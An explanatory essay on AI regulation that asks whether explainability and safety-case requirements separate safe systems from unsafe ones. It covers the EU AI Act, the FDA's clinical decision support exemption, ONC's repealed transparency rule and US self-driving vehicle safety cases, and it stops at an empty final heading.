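# When Explainability Requirements Speed Up Deployment Instead of Restraining It

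## Explanation requirements and how to tell whether they restrain deployment

An explainability requirement makes permission to sell or use an automated system depend on an account of how the system works, why it gave a particular output, or why it is safe. Such rules exist in consumer credit, medicine, transport and public administration, and since 2024 in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. They respond to the difficulty of explaining systems such as neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent AI. A neural network learns its internal rules from data, and its developers cannot simply read those rules from the trained model. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces the concern to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, whose hand-written rules grew too tangled for users to follow. It dates the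 revival of explainability research to 2016, when deep learning needed tools to explain its results and the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

An explainability requirement can restrain deployment by blocking systems that lack an explanation, but it also permits deployment once the maker supplies an acceptable one. If the maker of an unsafe system can do this about as easily as the maker of a safe one, the requirement doesn't separate safe systems from unsafe ones. If it also replaces a check that did, unsafe systems come into use sooner than they would have without it. In US medical software, an explanation can take a product out of premarket review (a regulator's examination before sale), and makers of self-driving cars may write the safety argument for their own vehicles. How concerning this is depends on details that the term "explainability" tends to obscure.

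### Four things that rules call explanation

A decision explanation, the narrowest kind, is an account of why a system gave one particular output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from inputs to a conclusion. The paper argues that, to be useful in law, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a factor would have changed the result, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Under US credit law, for example, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons. Under the regulation quoted in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024), telling applicants that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is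 not enough.

A model explanation describes how the model works as a whole, which Beaudouin and colleagues call global explainability. It can range from the full source code and training data to a short overview like the one Google gives of its search engine. EU rules for online platforms require something closer to the overview. A platform must give a "reasoned description" of the main parameters behind its rankings, but it may keep the algorithm secret. If a model is inherently interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation, the model itself is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, and it may not match what the model computes. The same distinction applies to decision explanations.

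Documentation records what data the developer used, what the system is for, how accurate it was in tests and where it is likely to fail. It can be complete and useful without explaining how the system works. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It covers the hardware, software, operators and fallback procedures together, and it can succeed or fail without any account of the model's reasoning.

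Many of the rules that people discuss under "explainability" require only documentation or a safety case. Commentators most often cite Article 13 of the AI Act, which governs what the provider of a "high-risk" system (the developer who puts it on the market) must tell the deployer (the organisation that uses it). High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions for use must state the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight measures, hardware needs and expected lifetime. They must also include information relevant to explaining an output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 also imposes a general duty to make systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, but it does not specify what level of transparency is enough. Chung and colleagues complained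 in 2024 that the Act contains no precise explainability threshold.

The drafting history supports this. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) traced the Act's revisions in *Explainability in AI Policies* and found that the November 2022 text omitted a parliamentary committee's proposals for stronger explanation rights and emphasized technical documentation, logs and traceability. The final law restored a right to explanation in Article 86, but only for individual decisions. Comparisons between countries therefore have to treat documentation and explanation separately. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores transparency requirements and the use of explainability methods as separate items, so a law can earn full marks for documentation and none for explanation.

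### The parts of a requirement

Two rules can require the same kind of explanation but differ in whether they stop an unsafe system from being deployed. This depends on who must explain the system and to whom, who judges whether the explanation is adequate, whether anyone checks it against the system's behaviour, what happens if it is inadequate, and which other check it replaces.

Whether the AI Act's explanation requirements restrain deployment depends on the duty. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, find three layers of duties. The provider must compile a technical file on the system's design, logic and performance before sale. It must also write instructions for the deployer. The deployer must then explain decisions to the people they significantly affect, who can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations"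 of the system's role and the decision's main elements under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*. This last duty falls on an organisation that often did not build the model, and it arises only after the decision is made.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider judges adequacy. The European Commission's text of *Article 43*, which does not yet show the 2026 amendments, requires "internal control" for every listed category except biometrics, with no outside body involved. Under this procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the system complies. Biometric systems face an outside examiner in some circumstances, chiefly when the provider has not followed official technical standards.

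Those standards are mostly missing. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management. The legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but they did not hold back the systems those rules cover. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

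Explanations can be checked, but the people who receive them mostly cannot do it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed treating the explanation as a second system. A checker gives both systems the same input x. The AI system outputs a prediction ŷ, and the rule stated in the explanation yields a prediction ỹ. The checker then changes x slightly, for example by altering only the applicant's race, and compares the predictions again. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ and ŷ keep agreeing under such small changes. A regulator could measure how often they agree and require agreement in a stated share of cases, without seeing the source code.

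A loan applicant has no such access. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have brought approval, which may be true of the model. She saves for two years, assuming that being two years older makes no difference and that saving a little more than $14,000 can't hurt. Both assumptions can fail if the model has an irregular boundary between approval and refusal, and she can't tell from the explanation whether it does. Günther and colleagues want the provider to work out the range within which the advice holds and print it on a card beside the explanation. Regulators who rely on documentation face a similar problem. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) raises,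 but does not answer, the question of how the EU's AI Office can make sure that a model operates the way its documentation describes.

An explanation can pass the check and still be an accurate account of a bad system. Sovrano and colleagues built a score, from 0 to 1, for how well common explanation methods fit each provision of the Act. It averages ratings for the properties they infer from the law, mainly faithfulness to the model and stability under small changes of input, with a weight of 1 for mandatory properties, 0.75 for preferable ones and 0.5 for partial ones. The formula takes only an explanation method and an article of the Act as inputs, so it does not assess the system being explained. That is appropriate for a measure of explanations, and they warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. They also say that an explanation that correctly shows a model is discriminatory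 counts as faithful. Such an explanation stops the system only if its reader has a standard for judging the system itself and the power to refuse it.

It therefore matters what happens when an explanation requirement is not met. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC calls for Article 86 explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively. A successful challenge corrects that decision, but the system may go on making others. Chung and colleagues read the US credit rule as applying earlier, by barring lenders from using any model from which they cannot isolate the main factors behind a refusal.

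Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss explanation alongside two other tools: empirical evidence of a system's overall performance, and mathematical guarantees, which are available only for problems that can be completely specified. Strict liability is a further check, under which a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages whatever the manufacturer's reasons were. An explanation requirement can add to these checks or replace one of them, and its wording may be identical in both cases.

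### Faster than what?

"Acceleration" has three senses here. An explanation requirement can shorten the legal path to market, when writing the explanation takes less time than the review it replaces. It can widen adoption, when buyers or users accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. And it can avert a ban or a stricter rule, when legislators who were ready to prohibit a use agree to require an explanation from its operators instead. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a product may reach the market quickly but find no buyers.

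Whether an explainability requirement speeds up or slows deployment depends on what it is compared with. Beaudouin and colleagues report, from the UK's data protection regulator, that explainability can be a compliance burden that lengthens time to market. They also report that customers increasingly treat it as a mark of quality, and that makers of safety-critical systems may need explanations to obtain the certificates required to sell them. These findings are compatible because a duty to explain adds work compared with having no rule, but an explanation can help a product enter a market that is closed to uncertified products.

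Three baselines cover most disputes: no rule, an outcome test, and prohibition. An outcome test evaluates a system's measured results, whether or not anyone can explain them. If the claim is that an explanation requirement shortens the legal path, the natural comparison is with the review the product would otherwise have faced, which is often an outcome test. If the claim is that it widens adoption, the comparison is with what buyers would have done if no rule had produced the explanation. If the claim is that it averted a ban, the comparison is with the ban. This last claim is the hardest to prove because the evidence concerns a law that nobody passed.

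Whether an explanation requirement counts as a restraint on deployment can depend on what it is compared with. French law requires public bodies to be able to explain algorithmic decisions "in detail and in an intelligible form", and Beaudouin and colleagues infer that it appears to prohibit convolutional neural networks, a type common in image analysis, unless robust tools exist to explain them. This is a strong restraint compared with having no rule, but it is more permissive than a flat ban because the networks become lawful once officials accept an explanation tool as robust.

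An outcome test can also be less strict than an explanation requirement. Beaudouin and colleagues note that banks cite explainability as a reason for not adopting better-performing AI to detect money laundering. By one estimate, existing controls seize less than 1% of criminal transfers. A rule based only on detection rates would allow some of those AI systems. Here the explanation requirement holds back a useful product, and any fair account of these rules has to include that drawback.

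### Gates and rubber stamps

Bringing safe systems into use earlier is good, so a requirement should be judged by which systems it lets through rather than by whether it speeds up deployment. A requirement is a gate if unsafe systems are much more likely to fail it than safe ones, and failing it stops deployment. It is a rubber stamp if safe and unsafe systems pass it at about the same rate, and passing it grants permission to deploy.

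In an invented example, developers submit 100 systems, of which 80 are safe and 20 unsafe, but no one knows which are which. Review A passes 95% of the safe systems and 95% of the unsafe ones. Review B passes 90% of the safe systems and 25% of the unsafe ones.

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Unsafe systems that pass (of 20) | 19 | 5 |
| Total in use | 95 | 77 |
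| Unsafe share of those in use | 20% | 6.5% |
| Pass-rate ratio | 1 | 0.28 |

The last row is the measure of a gate:

pass-rate ratio = P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe)

The pass rate for unsafe systems divided by the pass rate for safe ones is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 for Review A and 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.28, for Review B. Before review, the odds that a system is unsafe are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds after a pass, which are still 0.25 under Review A but about 0.07 under Review B. A certificate from Review A therefore carries no information about safety. Review A still rejects five systems, four of them safe, and a regulator could cite those rejections as proof of rigour.

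If Review A replaces Review B, the number of systems in use rises from 77 to 95. Of the 18 additional systems, 4 are safe and 14 are unsafe. This acceleration is harmful, and it shows up only when Review A is compared with the right baseline. Review A looks like a mild restraint compared with having no rule, under which all 100 systems go into use, but compared with prohibition it allows 95 systems that would have stayed out of use.

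If developers must pass both Review A and Review B, and the two reviews err independently, about 68 safe systems and just under 5 unsafe ones get through. The combined ratio is still 0.28. Adding Review A to Review B therefore only causes some delay and a few wrongly rejected products, whereas replacing Review B with Review A makes deployment less safe.

The pass rates should be reported alongside the ratio, because a review can restrain deployment heavily without separating safe systems from unsafe ones. A review that passed one system in ten at random would also have a ratio of 1, yet it would leave only 10 systems in use, about 2 of them unsafe. Failing a review must also have consequences. If Review B's findings went into a report and developers could deploy regardless, all 20 unsafe systems would go into use despite the review's excellent ratio.

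The example also assumes a fixed pool of candidates, but real requirements can change the pool. A developer who has to explain a model may find and fix a fault, so even a review with a ratio of 1 can do some good before submission. Requirements can also make the pool worse. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a duty to explain may lead people to discard a more accurate system for one whose explanation is more appealing or more legally defensible.

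These figures don't show that explanation reviews resemble Review A or that tests resemble Review B. Regulators seldom have the evidence to find out, because the systems they reject never build up a record in use. The most direct method would be to give reviewers a mix of sound systems and systems with known faults, then count how many of each they approve.

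## Medical software: an explanation can remove the need for review

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that carries more than a low risk usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. This includes software that counts as a medical device. There are three main routes to permission. Most makers use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. They can often do this through laboratory and performance tests, without a clinical trial. The De Novo route is for products of low or moderate risk that have no equivalent already on sale. If the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device, and makers of later products can claim equivalence to the first one. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the maker must show reasonable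 assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials.

Some software can avoid all three routes. Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the device law. Under that section, CDS is not a device at all if its developer intends it to meet four criteria:

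1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

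Criterion 4 is an explainability requirement, and software that meets it and the other three criteria needs no premarket review. The reason for this exemption is reasonable. FDA doesn't review medical textbooks, because doctors read them critically and make up their own minds. If software shows its reasoning as openly as a textbook does, the doctor can serve as the safety check. The exemption's safety therefore depends on how well doctors can find errors by reading the explanation.

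### FDA's reading of the exemption, 2017 to 2026

FDA published a first draft of its interpretation in December 2017, a second draft in September 2019 and a final version in September 2022. It replaced the 2022 version with a new final version on 6 January 2026, which it reissued with a correction on 29 January. Over these versions, FDA changed its view of which software meets the four criteria in the statute. The criteria themselves stayed the same, as officials pointed out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an industry briefing held that March.

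The 2017 draft called for explanations that would let the professional reach the same recommendation unaided. A professional could easily do that for a program that checks two drugs against a published list of interactions, but probably not for a model with thousands of learned parameters. Industry objected strongly, and Citeline's *Industry Optimistic About Second CDS Draft Guidance* reported that FDA responded in 2019 with a more risk-based draft that could leave fewer developers under regulation. In that draft, FDA proposed not to enforce the device rules for some software aimed at non-serious conditions, even if the professional could not review the basis for its recommendations.

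FDA dropped the risk tiers in 2022 and narrowed the exemption. Software that gave one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, now failed Criterion 3, because FDA thought such output directed the professional's judgment instead of supporting it. McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 text "set a dismal record for pushback".

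The 2026 version reversed much of this. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, one of the main changes was a more relaxed reading of Criterion 3 that permits single recommendations. *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) quotes FDA presenting the new text as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA's advice on Criterion 4 hardly changed, but the explanation now matters more because a product that gives a single recommendation used to face device regulation for that reason alone and can now avoid it by meeting the other criteria.

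In 2022 FDA treated urgency as a reason for failing Criterion 3. On 6 January it moved urgency to Criterion 4 but, as The National Law Review noted, left the old wording in at least one place. The text reissued on 29 January deletes that wording. The correction has a practical effect because FDA's new leniency covers only software that fails Criterion 3 and meets all the other requirements. Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, so it cannot benefit.

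### What the developer must explain, and who checks

In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the text of 29 January, the agency recommends that the developer give the professional four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- the product's purpose, its intended professional users and its patient population;
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
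- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data, and the results of clinical studies;
- with each recommendation, relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected input values.

Most of this is documentation. The information about the individual patient is closer to an explanation of a decision. FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to their patient, for example which criteria in a practice guideline the patient met. Developers of complex or proprietary software have to provide the same background as other developers, but they don't have to use an inherently interpretable model. FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the general approaches a developer may summarise.

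In these recommendations, FDA does not ask for a test of whether the explanation matches what the model computes, such as the one Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed. It also sets no minimum accuracy. The developer reports its validation results, and the professional decides whether they are good enough.

Two FDA examples show how much a program's classification depends on what it discloses. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies closest to the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and lists the drugs' warnings. FDA does not consider it a device. Another program ranks approved depression treatments in much the same way, but without providing the full reports, identifying the closest studies, or showing the warnings. FDA considers that program a device.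 The agency does not mention how often either program ranks the treatments well.

In another example, software reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. FDA classes it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it considers, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The developer could add this information to the labelling or the output without changing the model. The software would then meet Criterion 4, with the same error rate as before. If the model were opaque, the developer would need a post-hoc explanation to identify the influential variables, which FDA does not rule out.

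The developer also decides whether its explanation is adequate. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), developers have spent years analyzing the key words of the four criteria to work out whether their own products are devices. They can ask FDA for a determination or a meeting beforehand, but they don't have to. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods as long as the professional can still review the basis of the recommendations.

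FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their explanations work. At the March briefing, an FDA official was asked what evidence would be suitable and said the agency had no specific recommendations, but might request such evidence if a question arose about a product. By then the product may already be in use. Before sale, nobody outside the company has to read the explanation or test it with a doctor. Developers do have some incentive to be careful, because they risk enforcement if they judge their own product wrongly.

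### Single answers and the 24-hour example

FDA's new policy on single recommendations is enforcement discretion, meaning that the agency chooses not to apply rules that it legally could. The policy applies when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so FDA could regulate it again by changing the guidance, without new legislation from Congress.

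The agency illustrates the policy with a program that predicts cardiovascular events, and then varies the program to show where the policy stops.

| Version of the program | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | Device rules not enforced | One appropriate output, and the doctor has time to review its basis |
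| Also uses genomic data with no established relevance | Regulated device | The genomic data do not qualify as an input for exempt software |
| Uses the original inputs but predicts an event within 24 hours | Regulated device | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |

The 24-hour version has the same inputs and the same kind of output as the original, and its explanation could be identical too. FDA regulates it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The agency expects this bias to grow when a doctor has no time to consider other information. It is sensible to be strict here, because an explanation offers no protection if nobody has time to read it.

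A doctor with plenty of time may still miss the errors. Suppose the long-term version underestimates risk by a third in women under fifty. A doctor sees a low score for a patient of 45, along with her normal blood pressure and a description of the validation study. Nothing looks wrong, so the doctor doesn't prescribe preventive treatment. Comparing the predictions with what happened to several thousand women over the following years would reveal the error. A premarket reviewer can demand that comparison, but a doctor can't make it during a consultation and will notice the problem only if the developer reports results for younger women separately. FDA asks developers to describe their data and results well enough for doctors to spot untested groups or highly variable performance, which would help in this case if the developer had checked the results for younger women.

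The 24-hour cutoff is also less firm than the example suggests. At the briefing, FDA officials said that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail Criterion 4, and that use in an intensive care unit does not by itself make software a device. The test is whether the doctor has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation, which the developer is the first to judge.

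The developer also judges whether only one option is appropriate. FDA gives examples of this condition but does not define it. One is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Several antibiotics may be reasonable for one infection, so the judgment that only one is appropriate is a medical claim that an outside reviewer might have wanted to test.

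### What an exempt product avoids

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes CDS that meets the four criteria as "exempted from regulation as a medical device". The developer of such software needs no 510(k) clearance, De Novo grant or premarket approval, either for the first version or for later changes that keep the software within the exemption. A device maker must also register with FDA and list its products, follow the agency's quality-system rules, report deaths and serious injuries that its products may have caused, and report certain corrections and recalls. These duties continue after sale, and none of them apply to exempt software.

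The loss of injury reporting is serious because the exemption relies on professionals to notice bad recommendations. If a doctor in Ohio notices one and tells the developer, the device law does not require the developer to tell FDA, and a doctor in Texas may keep using the same software unaware of the problem.

Congress kept two safeguards. Software that meets the legal definition of the highest-risk class of device cannot use the exemption. The health secretary can also bring a particular software function back under device regulation, after notice and a comment period, by finding that it would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Someone must first bring the problem to the department's attention.

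Exempt developers file nothing, so FDA's records can't show how many products use the exemption. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 295 of them that year, but these are all regulated products. No one can calculate how often unsafe software passes Criterion 4 compared with safe software either, because developers classify their own products and there is no list of those that passed or those whose developers looked at the criteria and gave up.

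### How the same clause restrains developers

The exemption leaves much medical AI under review. Software that analyses a scan, a heart tracing, a genetic sequence or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor is a device, however well its developer explains it. So is software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers. FDA's list of regulated examples also includes alarms for stroke and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and a program that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger hospital. The National Law Review warns developers that FDA might regard many health care settings as time-critical.

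A developer that can't or won't explain its product also has to go through review, as the mammography example shows. Criterion 4 is therefore a restraint compared with having no rule, and it gives developers a reason to disclose information they might prefer to keep private. It may also lead some developers to find faults before sale, because they have to do a validation study before they can describe it.

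Much of the software that is exempt from review is fairly simple. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings that a patient is allergic to a prescribed drug, reminders about cancer screening, and alerts when a doctor orders the same test twice. Requiring a 510(k) for each of these would delay useful products and probably prevent little harm.

The review that exempt products miss is limited. The Regulatory Review reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2 percent of the AI devices the FDA has cleared. A 510(k) rests on comparison with an older product, which is a weaker check than a trial that measures patient outcomes. But the maker must still submit evidence to the FDA, which can refuse clearance.

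Most of the points that make the exemption as a whole look like a reasonable compromise are not about explanation. The rules on images and signals keep software under review because of the data it uses, and the rule on urgency does so because of the setting, so a better label cannot exempt that software. The quality of the explanation decides the outcome only for software that uses ordinary medical information in non-urgent decisions. If such software fails the explanation requirement, its developer can add the missing disclosures and try again without changing the model. If the software is unsafe, the added disclosures exempt it from review but reduce the danger only if a professional reads them, recognises the problem and decides not to use it.

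### Language models

This arrangement works less well for language models because they can produce a plausible rationale for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. An FDA official who was asked how Criterion 4 applies to them said that software built on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. That is consistent with the statute, which makes no exception for any kind of algorithm. But a rationale that a model writes alongside its answer may not describe how it reached the answer. Checking the rationale against the medical literature is worthwhile, but it may not show a doctor what produced the recommendation or when it is likely to fail. The Regulatory Review cites estimates that language models used for clinical decision support hallucinate, or make things up, at rates of 8 to 20 percent.

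The exemption also assumes that a developer can determine in advance what its software will do. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether they could induce two popular language models to give the kind of output that would make them medical devices. Both readily did so across a range of clinical scenarios, although FDA had not authorised any language model as a CDS device. The law classifies a function largely by what its developer intends, but a language model's output depends heavily on what the user asks. A developer may label a product as a source of treatment options for chronic illness, and a nurse may still ask it what to do about a collapsing patient. Unless the developer has built in reliable limits, the model may answer with an emergency directive, a function FDA would regulate if the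 developer had advertised it.

### The federal transparency rule and its repeal

A separate federal rule briefly required explanations of predictive software without offering an exemption in return. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the same department as FDA, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

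From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a readmission risk score, to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how its developer would monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

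The list overlaps heavily with what FDA recommends under Criterion 4, which helps software avoid FDA review. But supplying the 31 attributes did not exempt a developer from that review, because HTI-1 added a duty to whatever checks already applied. HTI-1 also did not test whether a tool was safe, since a developer could satisfy its disclosure requirements by accurately describing a poor one.

ONC is now abolishing these requirements. Its proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for the AI disclosures. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).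 But it still ends both the source attributes and the risk-management duty when it takes effect on 28 December 2026.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed it. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. These staff have more time to read the disclosures than clinicians do during care, and they can refuse to buy the product.

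Leaving safety to FDA works for tools that FDA regulates, but not for exempt CDS, which FDA leaves to the judgment of the professional using it. Nonalgorithmic concludes that for many decision-support tools the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard, and that hospitals will get the old disclosures only if they require them in their contracts. This slightly overstates the need for contracts, because developers who want the exemption still have reason to disclose much of the same information under Criterion 4. But FDA's list is a recommendation that developers can depart from, and it doesn't include a duty to monitor how the tool performs after sale.

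ONC's finding about clinicians also raises doubts about FDA's exemption. If doctors seldom open a description of a tool's data and validation, they probably don't use it to review the basis of each recommendation. The comparison isn't exact, because exempt software can put its reasons next to the recommendation, where a doctor is more likely to see them than on a separate page. In its 2026 text, FDA encourages this by advising developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and to avoid overloading the reader, but developers do not have to show that doctors read the information.

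## Self-driving vehicles: a safety case written by the manufacturer

A carmaker in the United States needs no federal approval before it sells a new model, whereas a maker of medical software must go through premarket review unless it has an exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. NHTSA tests cars already on sale, investigates suspected defects and orders recalls.

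Self-certification works tolerably well for brakes, because a standard can set a stopping distance and anyone with a test track can measure it. No federal standard sets a similar test for driving, so a self-driving car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet every federal standard and still drive badly. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that the brake standard does not cover whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment, which NHTSA calls "an independent question".

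Vehicles without those controls do need permission, because some standards presuppose a human driver. NHTSA may exempt them if it finds, among other things, that they are at least as safe as vehicles that comply. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel doesn't need this exemption, even if its software is poor. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, another law firm's analysis, puts the limit on exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption for its robotaxis in the summer of 2026. Techdirt reported in September that Tesla had put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process, and NHTSA opened an investigation after the cars were already in use.

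### From a voluntary letter to a safety case

NHTSA first tried to fill the gap by asking developers to describe their own safety work. In September 2016 it requested a voluntary safety assessment letter covering 15 topics, including cybersecurity, ethical considerations and how the system detects and responds to objects. It wanted the letter about four months before a developer began testing a new feature on public roads. NHTSA also raised the possibility of premarket approval, but this would have required a new law, which Congress did not pass.

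A year later, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced the letter with a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. The new guidance covered 12 topics and left out ethics and privacy. NHTSA encouraged developers to publish their assessments but did not require them to submit anything, and told them they did not need to delay testing or deployment. Several companies published glossy reports, but a developer with nothing good to report did not have to publish one.

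UL 4600, a voluntary standard published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, is more demanding. It calls for an independently assessed safety case with evidence for each claim. For example, a developer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians at night, argue that laser sensors work in darkness and compensate for the cameras, and offer a thousand test runs with dummies as evidence. An assessor can then ask whether any of the dummies were lying down. UL 4600 includes long lists of hazards and topics to prompt such questions, but it sets no crash rate that a vehicle must achieve. Its value depends heavily on whether the assessor is willing to ask awkward questions and whether the developer has to answer them.

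In 2021 NHTSA also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which produced evidence of what vehicles had done on the road. NHTSA loosened the order in 2025 but still uses it. Covington describes an investigation that the agency opened in May 2026 into Avride, a robotaxi developer. Crash reports and video from Texas had raised doubts about how Avride's cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

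AV STEP, which NHTSA proposed in the last days of the Biden administration, would have been a voluntary federal programme that included independent assessment of developers' safety processes. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary programme was not comprehensive enough. Ten years after the first letter, federal law still did not require developers to explain why their self-driving cars were safe.

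### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 7390 that Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February, the safety case would become compulsory. A manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless it had developed a safety case containing:

- a description of the hardware and software, including sensors and backup systems;
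- the conditions the system is designed for, such as particular roads, weather and hours, and how it performs each part of the driving task in them;
- the engineering methods and hazard analyses behind the design;
- an analysis of the system's safety performance, with the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used;
- an explanation of how the system "anticipates and responds to any potential crash";
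- a description of any signals that warn other road users when the vehicle makes an emergency stop;
- an explanation of how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as responding appropriately to pedestrians, obeying traffic law and stopping safely when it can't continue.

All this has to support "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the system will not present an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer draws the conclusion, writes the argument for it and chooses the acceptance criteria. One developer might accept one injury crash per million miles and another five, and both could write a complete and honest safety case. If nobody outside the companies compares the two cases, the requirement separates safe systems from unsafe ones only to the extent that writing the document makes a developer notice its own mistakes.

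NHTSA could request the safety case under its existing power to demand information from manufacturers. It could fine a manufacturer that had no safety case, and it could write rules about what a safety case must contain. By 30 September 2027, it would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the driving system. Requiring one for each version is stricter than it looks, because developers update their software often and a change that fixes one behaviour can break another. If NHTSA missed the deadline, its only stated duty would be to explain the delay to Congress.

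NHTSA would have difficulty rejecting a bad safety case. The law requires vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms", but Sidley points out that the competencies in the draft bill depend on words like "sufficient" and "appropriately". If NHTSA judged a safety case inadequate, the manufacturer could reply that reasonable engineers disagree about how to respond appropriately to a cyclist. The bill allows objective rules on the document's contents, but a rule that a safety case must discuss cyclists is easy to satisfy.

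A bill for driverless trucks, part of the larger transport package H.R. 8870, has a clearer benchmark. Manufacturers would have to show that their trucks perform at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), which describes a committee vote despite its title. That is still hard to measure, but a manufacturer could fail to meet it.

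### What a manufacturer gets in return

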